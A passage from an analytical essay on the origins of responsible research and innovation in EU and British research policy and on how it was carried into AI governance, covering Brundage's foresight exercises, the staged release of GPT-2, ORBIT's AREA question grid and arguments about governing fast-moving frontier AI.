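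In 2011 René von Schomberg, a Commission official with a doctorate in philosophy and STS, defined RRI as a "transparent, interactive process" in which innovators and the rest of society respond to one another's concerns. Together they should ensure that both the innovation process and the products it brings to market are ethically acceptable, sustainable and good for society. He based his standard for what is good for society on the EU treaties, whose aims include sustainable development, social justice, equality between women and men, and a competitive economy. This gave RRI stated goals, whereas the British framework left the goals open. However, the treaties give no rule for resolving conflicts between these goals, and competitiveness and sustainability often conflict.

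CSPO had far less to do with the Commission's policy than with the British framework. The policy came out of a crisis of legitimacy and a fight over budgets and staff. Its wording is further evidence of this, since the definitions the Commission used in 2011 and 2014 do not mention anticipation, the idea most closely associated with Arizona. Anticipation had become part of the definition by 2021, and Griessler and colleagues attribute the idea to academic researchers.

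Richard Owen and Mario Pansera argued in 2019 that responsible innovation (RI) and RRI are different things, although many authors use the terms interchangeably. They describe RI as an academic approach that tries to change institutions so that innovation becomes more anticipatory, reflexive, inclusive and responsive, and RRI as a "policy artefact" of the Commission, made up of rather disparate agendas. Griessler and colleagues, who had worked on many EU-funded RRI projects, doubt that the two are so separate. They compare the two camps to a high church, devoted to theory, and a low church, devoted to getting policy through. The camps depended on each other, since academics needed the Commission's money and officials needed ideas. The two approaches also overlapped in practice. The EU-funded Human Brain Project used AREA, according to Alfred, and engaged more than 3,300 citizens. Owen and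 Pansera are right about where the two ideas came from and what they contain, but the same people often worked on both.

### The six keys

RRI reached its high point in Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014–2020, which had a budget of nearly €80 billion. The Commission's first proposal left RRI out, and the European Parliament had to ask for it. RRI then became a "cross-cutting issue", which every part of the programme was supposed to address, and a dedicated programme called Science with and for Society received €462 million, about 0.6% of the total budget.

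To put RRI into practice, the Commission organised it under six "keys": public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access, ethics and governance. Ethics and governance later merged, leaving five. The keys largely matched work the Commission was already funding. Arie Rip, the Dutch scholar associated with constructive technology assessment, wrote that they had more to do with the bureaucracy of keeping the programme going than with the foundations of RRI.

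In *Improve Alignment Of Research Policy And Societal Values* (Science, 2020), Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues tested how far the keys had spread. They reviewed policy documents from 19 parts of Horizon 2020, interviewed 257 people from seven stakeholder groups, and searched the stated objectives of all 13,644 projects then listed, using 10 to 12 keywords for each key. RRI was present in high-level strategy, less evident in the funding calls and largely absent from the criteria for judging proposals. People mostly referred to it without understanding the definition, or as an "empty signifier". The article also cites a survey of more than 3,100 researchers with Horizon 2020 grants, the vast majority of whom were unfamiliar with RRI.

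Like the British keyword search, this one can miss what projects did, because a project can publish all its results openly without listing open access among its objectives. Novitzky and colleagues also note that the programme was still running when they studied it. Their finding about the assessment criteria is more reliable, because it concerns what the Commission itself wrote. Those criteria usually left out RRI, so applicants could skip it without hurting their chances. EPSRC also left responsible innovation out of the assessment criteria in all but two of the calls that mentioned it.

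### After Horizon 2020

RRI was losing support inside the Commission by 2014. In June 2015 Carlos Moedas, the new research commissioner, announced three goals of his own: open innovation, open science and openness to the world. Horizon Europe, the programme for 2021–2027, dropped RRI as a cross-cutting issue and has no successor to Science with and for Society. Activities related to RRI now share a €400 million budget line with other reforms of the research system, and that line covers 14 kinds of action.

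Promoting RRI is still one of the operational objectives of Horizon Europe's main implementing programme. A recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, says the programme should involve citizens in designing "responsible research and innovation (RRI) agendas". At least one of the old RRI keys, open science, now affects who gets funded, because Horizon Europe assesses proposals partly on their open science practices.

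The next programme, for 2028–2034, is still under negotiation. When the Commission published its proposal in July 2025, UKRO observed in *European Commission publishes budget proposal for 2028-2034* that competitiveness and strategic autonomy had become central to the EU's agenda. A draft that Agence Europe obtained shortly beforehand had four pillars: excellent science, "competitiveness and society", innovation, and the European Research Area. The Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (24 June 2026), a text for the member states' partial negotiating position, leaves the funding amounts open until governments settle the wider EU budget. Academics have meanwhile adapted, for example in *Advancing Open, Responsible Research and Innovation* (2025), a working paper from the EU-funded project REINFORCING that merges RRI with open science under the name ORRI.

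### A new label for business as usual?

Stilgoe and Guston had worried that responsible innovation might become a new label for what everyone was already doing. In 2013 the European Commission drew up four options for strengthening RRI, ranging from no change to binding law, and chose the one called "improved business as usual". *Reviewing responsible research and innovation* (Cuppen, van de Grift and Pesch, 2019) summarizes Stevienna de Saille's finding that during the eurozone crisis EU institutions recast RRI as a way to speed up innovation for immediate growth. In Britain, some interviewees saw the same problem on a smaller scale, with colleagues relabelling ethics review and outreach as responsible innovation.

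Owen and colleagues accept that a harsh reader could call the British policy a failure, but reply that it was still young. The research councils' earlier campaign to make academics care about the impact of their work took about a decade, and it came with money, formal requirements and penalties. They want responsible innovation to count in Britain's periodic national assessment of university research, which influences how much funding each university gets. Novitzky and colleagues similarly blame how the Commission carried out the policy, not the idea behind it, and call the progress "nontrivial" given the history of science.

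The reply is partly plausible. Researchers seldom wrote about responsible innovation unless a call demanded it, so stricter calls would very likely lead them to write about it more. It is unclear whether stricter calls would change the research itself, because neither Owen's team nor Novitzky's compared projects that faced a requirement with similar projects that did not, and both mostly measured mentions of responsible innovation rather than decisions. Stricter rules could also make the relabelling worse, since researchers would have to write about AREA to win a grant even if it had no effect on their work.

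Critics of the keys argue that they pushed aside the question of what research is for, which none of the six addresses. A project could publish openly, recruit equal numbers of women and men, pass its ethics review, visit schools and hold a public meeting while developing a technology that nobody needs. The main assessment, by Novitzky and colleagues, could not have detected this problem because it used the keys as its criteria.

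Supporters of the keys answer that officials could explain them, measure them and attach them to policies that already had backing, whereas academic theories of responsibility were too vague to last in EU policymaking. Gender equality and open access are also worth having whatever one thinks of RRI. Some researchers still pursued larger questions. Roger Strand and Jack Spaapen describe a habit they call "subversive humanism", in which grant holders complied with the keys in their formal reports but treated them much more freely in their academic work.

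The British experience suggests that the keys were not the main obstacle. EPSRC never adopted them and, in its AREA framework, explicitly tells researchers to reflect on the purposes of their work. Yet Owen's interviewees described scientists who took the social value of their research for granted, or argued for it only to win a grant. Peer reviewers seldom challenged those arguments, and EPSRC staff thought they were unlikely to send such a small part of a proposal to a social scientist for review.

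## How have these ideas been carried into responsible AI, and do they work there?

These ideas have reached AI by two routes. At ASU, Miles Brundage, a doctoral student of Guston's, used the 2013 framework to assess how people were governing AI, then tried out several foresight methods. In Britain, a project called ORBIT expanded EPSRC's AREA framework into a grid of questions for computing researchers. Plenty of other work on AI uses the words "responsible" and "anticipatory", but the words alone do not show that it drew on the work at ASU or the British framework.

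### Guston's student turns to AI

Brundage's *Artificial Intelligence and Responsible Innovation* (2016) draws on earlier research in responsible innovation, citing Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten as well as Fisher's work on midstream modulation. Brundage wrote it for a conference in Oxford in September 2013. The National Science Foundation funded him through the Virtual Institute for Responsible Innovation, and he thanks Guston and Fisher for their comments.

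He complained that writers on AI's social effects discussed one application at a time, which gave little help to researchers working on anything else. He wanted AI researchers to routinely think through the social consequences of design choices, reflect on which applications they chose and why, and ask the public what it wants from AI and what it needs to know.

*Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, 2019), the dissertation that followed, assessed AI governance against the framework's four dimensions. Guston chaired the committee and Fisher sat on it. Brundage found that people working on responsible innovation and people working on AI governance had mostly ignored each other, and he judged AI weak on all four dimensions.

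On anticipation, he compared AI with energy. Energy analysts can draw on decades of official statistics and on the reviews of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, while people writing about AI's future usually started from scratch. In 2005 the main American AI association published a collection of essays on the field's next 25 years that mentioned neural networks, now the dominant approach, only once, in passing.

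On inclusion, Brundage examined the White House's 2016 public workshops on AI, two of which he had attended. They were mostly lectures followed by questions. He preferred the public forums on asteroids that NASA had held with ASU's help, one of which he had helped to facilitate. At these forums, a representative sample of lay people studied the options before NASA chose among them. On reflexivity, he cited a survey in which AI researchers wrongly assumed that their colleagues shared their views on how soon various advances would arrive.

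He found little responsiveness either. Most principles for AI were too abstract to affect anyone's daily work, and people ignored some of the specific ones. For example, a team convened by a British research council proposed in 2011 that robots should not deceive vulnerable users about being machines, but Saudi Arabia later gave honorary citizenship to a talking robot called Sophia.

This was one person's reading of the field, and he gave no scoring rule others could use to check it. The field also changed quickly. By December 2023, slides for Andrew Maynard's talk at CSPO (2023) described national AI policy as having gone "from near nothing to full blown pre-legislative discussion".

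### A technology with no particular purpose

Brundage's main addition to the framework is to argue that AI is a general-purpose technology. Economists put electricity and computers in this class because people use them almost everywhere, keep improving them and build further inventions on them. Brundage concedes that AI fits one common criterion less well, that of having a distinct technical core, because AI researchers use many different methods.

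The Arizona methods are harder to apply to general-purpose technologies. The blood-and-saliva scanner at ASU had one purpose, so workshop participants could ask what would happen if it worked well. A language model, which generates text by predicting what comes next, can help people write poetry or propaganda, copies of it cost very little, and nobody can list its uses in advance. Planners can still track underlying abilities. For example, someone who expects computers to get better at recognizing images can prepare for changes in both surveillance and medical scanning.

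Brundage concludes from this that responsible AI depends heavily on how developers decide whether to publish a system and how rival developers coordinate, both of which researchers on responsible innovation had neglected. He searched the *Journal of Responsible Innovation* for "game theory" and found no results.

His main example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Brundage, who by then worked on AI policy at the company, co-wrote the announcement. OpenAI released a small version first and larger ones over the following months, so that it could study misuse before doing anything irreversible. When the largest version came out that November, a public website was running it within an hour.

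Staged release is the kind of small, repeated correction that anticipatory governance recommends. It also resembles the stage-gate in SPICE, except that OpenAI judged its own model. The method suited GPT-2 because large models were expensive to build, so only a few organisations had to coordinate. Brundage thinks it would help less with a new algorithm. One other group, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, also released a model in stages. Brundage is the link between OpenAI's decision and responsible innovation, but he does not claim that the literature led OpenAI to that decision.

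### Trying the methods out

The most influential of Brundage's exercises was a workshop on the malicious use of AI in February 2017, which he chaired with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. About three dozen specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, counterterrorism and machine learning discussed which threats were plausible, then voted on which countermeasures would be useful and feasible. The organisers sent drafts of the resulting report to dozens more experts and published it a year later. The report anticipated fake media in general, but not the pornographic videos with other people's faces inserted that appeared while the organisers were still writing it.

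In June 2017 Brundage and Lauren Keeler, another member of his committee, ran a scenario workshop in Oxford for 11 people, most of them experts. The group chose two uncertainties: whether countries and companies would compete or cooperate over AI, and whether governments would treat it as a security matter. Combining them gave four possible worlds, including one with arms control for AI and one that participants called "The Market for AI". Brundage thought the exercise valuable because earlier discussions had often conflated the two uncertainties. But the group spent so long choosing the uncertainties that it had no time to turn the four worlds into proper stories.

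He had predicted that participants would become less sure of their forecasts, but their average confidence barely changed, going from 58.75 to 58.59 on a scale of 100. The nine people who answered both surveys agreed that AI research was open at the time, but disagreed about whether it should stay that way. Three wanted it completely or mostly open, four wanted it mostly closed, and two wanted an even mixture.

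Brundage and his collaborator David Kristoffersson also tried to build a computer model of openness, but they never finished it. They could find no accepted way to calculate what happens when developers share everything they know. If one has capabilities worth 10 and another has 20, for example, both might end up at 20, at 30, or somewhere else. They tried several rules, but capabilities often shot up implausibly. Brundage still considers the model useful because trying to build it showed how little anyone had worked out about a much-debated subject.

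Brundage found game theory more useful. Earlier analysts had treated competition over AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Brundage suggested that it might be a stag hunt, in which both sides do best by cooperating but neither wants to cooperate alone. Let *a* be each side's payoff when both cooperate, *b* the payoff for cheating a cooperator, *c* the payoff for cooperating with a cheat, and *d* the payoff when both cheat. In a stag hunt, *a* > *b* ≥ *d* > *c*, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma *b* is larger than *a*.

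If one side thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when *p*(*a* − *b*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *c*). Brundage's later paper with Amanda Askell and Gillian Hadfield lists five conditions that favour cooperation, one for each variable: high trust (*p*), a large shared benefit (*a*), little advantage from cheating (*b*), little exposure to being cheated (*c*) and a large shared loss if everyone cheats (*d*). People might change any of these. A safety standard with penalties, for example, would lower *b*. Nobody has measured the payoffs, so the model can't be used to tell which game AI developers are actually playing.

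Brundage concludes that the methods have "substantial potential". His evidence is mostly that participants found the exercises useful and that some new questions came up, and he was judging exercises he had organised himself. Scenario planning first served an oil company, and he also warns that such tools may entrench a small group's power if only that group uses them.

### ORBIT's sixteen questions

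The British work stays closer to its source. ORBIT's *The EPSRC AREA framework, explained for researchers* applies each of EPSRC's four verbs under four headings (process, product, purpose and people), which gives sixteen points at which a team should stop and think. The first three headings match the groups of questions in the 2013 framework, and "people" is an addition.

ORBIT's *AREA 4P Framework* calls the entries "scaffolding questions" for computing research. A fuller version, ORBIT's *Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT* (2018), links the headings to features of computing that make responsibility difficult. One is "logical malleability", meaning that a programmer can make the same machine do almost anything. This is close to Brundage's point about generality. Another is the "problem of many hands", where so many people contribute to a system that nobody is clearly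 answerable for it.

Suppose a university team wants to train a model that listens to ambulance calls and alerts the call handler to a probable cardiac arrest. This is how ORBIT's questions under "anticipate" might apply to it:

| Heading | ORBIT's question | What the team might find |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Is the planned research methodology acceptable? | Callers in an emergency cannot give meaningful consent to the use of their recordings. |
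| Product | Will the products be socially desirable? | Some patients get help sooner, but false alarms send ambulances away from others. |
| Purpose | Why should this research be undertaken? | Patients may be dying because there are too few ambulances, which the model would not fix. |
| People | Have we included the right stakeholders? | The team has consulted doctors, but no call handlers and nobody with a speech impairment. |

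The other three verbs take each finding further. Under "reflect", the team might notice that it has assumed handlers will overrule a false alarm. Under "engage", the handlers might explain that nobody would dare to, because an inquiry would blame them if the patient died. Under "act", the team has to change something, and could have the system suggest a question for the handler to ask instead of announcing a diagnosis. ORBIT treats this step as essential, since without it the other three become "an audit trail rather than a working method".

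The grid works well here because everyone knows what the model is for. A company training a general language model would have trouble with the "product" row, since the same system might answer ambulance calls, write advertisements or do many other things. The company could consider broad kinds of misuse, but most of the useful answers would have to come from whoever adapted the model later.

Teachers have used the grid in their courses. The University of Nottingham has a deck of cards "inspired by the AREA-4Ps framework", with one card for each combination, and the University of Edinburgh has used AREA cards with the same four headings to teach design students. ORBIT, which offers training in AREA, writes that "countless research proposals" have used it, though Owen's team found very few that had among EPSRC proposals up to 2017. Training materials cannot show whether AI projects turn out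 differently. ORBIT promises that every workshop participant will leave with an analysis of their own work, but participants would still have to act on that analysis to change a system.

### Shared vocabulary

Britain's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems research programme borrowed from both European traditions, at least on its website. Its page explaining RRI quotes von Schomberg's definition and the one by Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, according to the links in the ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation and AI* (2025), but a research team that quotes a definition commits itself to very little.

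The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses Arizona's term "anticipatory governance" for AI. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out an approach with five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. The paper takes these from the OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024), and its reference list includes nothing by Guston, Stilgoe or their colleagues.

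The OECD's 2024 framework may draw indirectly on this earlier work. Its summary recommends "upstream engagement", one of the British sources of the 2013 framework, and encourages interdisciplinary work that brings social considerations into engineering, much like integration at ASU. But the summary gives no references, and by 2024 these ideas had circulated so widely that the OECD could have found them almost anywhere.

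### Too fast, too closed and too private?

The methods need time, access to the people doing the work, and someone outside the project with leverage over it, as EPSRC had over SPICE. All three may be missing at developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

The ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025) makes a version of this argument, warning that traditional governance frameworks may fail. OpenAI's o1 and Deep Research prepared the text, and Maynard, the initiative's director, reviewed and edited it. The text starts from AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems become increasingly able to improve themselves while countries and companies compete. Because it is an AI-drafted response to a scenario, it can pose the problem, but its premises need support from other sources.

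Private control is the easiest premise to support. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar observes that every sector of society depends on computer systems owned or controlled by companies that conduct or finance frontier AI research. Perset and colleagues report that AI's share of all venture capital investment rose from 3% in 2012 to 20% in 2021. EPSRC cannot use its grants to influence companies that don't apply for them. Governments may not want to slow these companies down either. BRAID's study *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* quotes the UK's AI plan as seeking a sector that can "scale and be competitive globally".

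Investors do have leverage, according to Perset and colleagues, because they can press a company while it is still deciding what to build. In 2023 Norway's $1.4 trillion wealth fund announced that it would ask AI companies in its portfolio to demonstrate accountability and risk management. Because the fund invests public money, its position is closer to EPSRC's than a private investor's would be. But a shareholder who asks for evidence of good management has much less control than a panel that can stop an experiment.

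Closedness covers two problems, the first of which is secrecy. Brundage described AI research in 2019 as typically very open, but doubted that this would last. Secrecy is awkward for responsible innovation because developers may withhold work for reasons of responsibility, as OpenAI did with the larger versions of GPT-2, and outsiders can't easily tell that motive from a commercial one.

The other problem is opacity, which remains even if a company publishes everything. Perset and colleagues say explainability and transparency can be particularly hard to achieve in advanced systems. In *Deep Learning Meets Deep Democracy*, Buhmann and Fieseler argue that opacity, together with the gap in knowledge between experts and citizens, undermines the public debate that responsible innovation requires. They look for a way to bring the industry's knowledge into a wider system of deliberation. Citizens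 then wouldn't have to understand the models themselves, but they would depend on explanations from people with a stake in the outcome.

Lazar notes that a company can release a new model to billions of people through a software update. Microsoft has added new OpenAI models to its Copilot assistant this way, and Amazon has rebuilt its Alexa assistant around newer models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that frontier research often takes a long time to become useful products, which would leave more time to wait and see. Both claims can be true, because slow adoption in hospitals gives hospital regulators time but doesn't help someone who wants to influence the model before its release.

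Lazar thinks anticipation becomes more necessary as technology moves faster. He argues that it is most worthwhile when a technology is advancing rapidly, little time separates discovery from use, the results could be very good or very bad, and people can still influence them. He accepts that critics have had good reasons to distrust anticipation, since it can feed marketing hype and draw attention away from present harms, and its record is poor. For example, some people forecast that AI-written content would single-handedly destroy democratic institutions, a prediction he calls premature.

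His remedy is to stay within a "technological horizon", meaning the futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know now about AI and the society that will use it. Within that horizon, researchers ask which features of the next plausible systems would make particular harms or benefits more likely. AI agents, for example, might remain unreliable for years, come to match a competent computer user, or far surpass one, and researchers can study the hazards of each case without predicting which will occur. This is close to what Nordmann allowed, since his "trivial" future also extends the world people already know.

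Lazar cites the case of discrimination by machine-learning systems as evidence that such work helps. Researchers showed early on that careless use of these systems would produce biased decisions, and he credits them with keeping the harm below what many had feared. That is plausible, but he doesn't compare this case with a place or an industry where nobody gave the warning, and the fears may have been exaggerated.

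Foresight limited to "plausible extensions" of today's systems also covers fewer years as AI development speeds up. The malicious-use report took twelve months, and events overtook part of it before publication. A national citizens' forum like the one CNS-ASU ran would struggle to keep pace with models that change every few months. Expert workshops are quicker, so developers in a hurry will tend to choose them. The public will then have less say in the cases where Brundage worried about a small group keeping foresight to itself.
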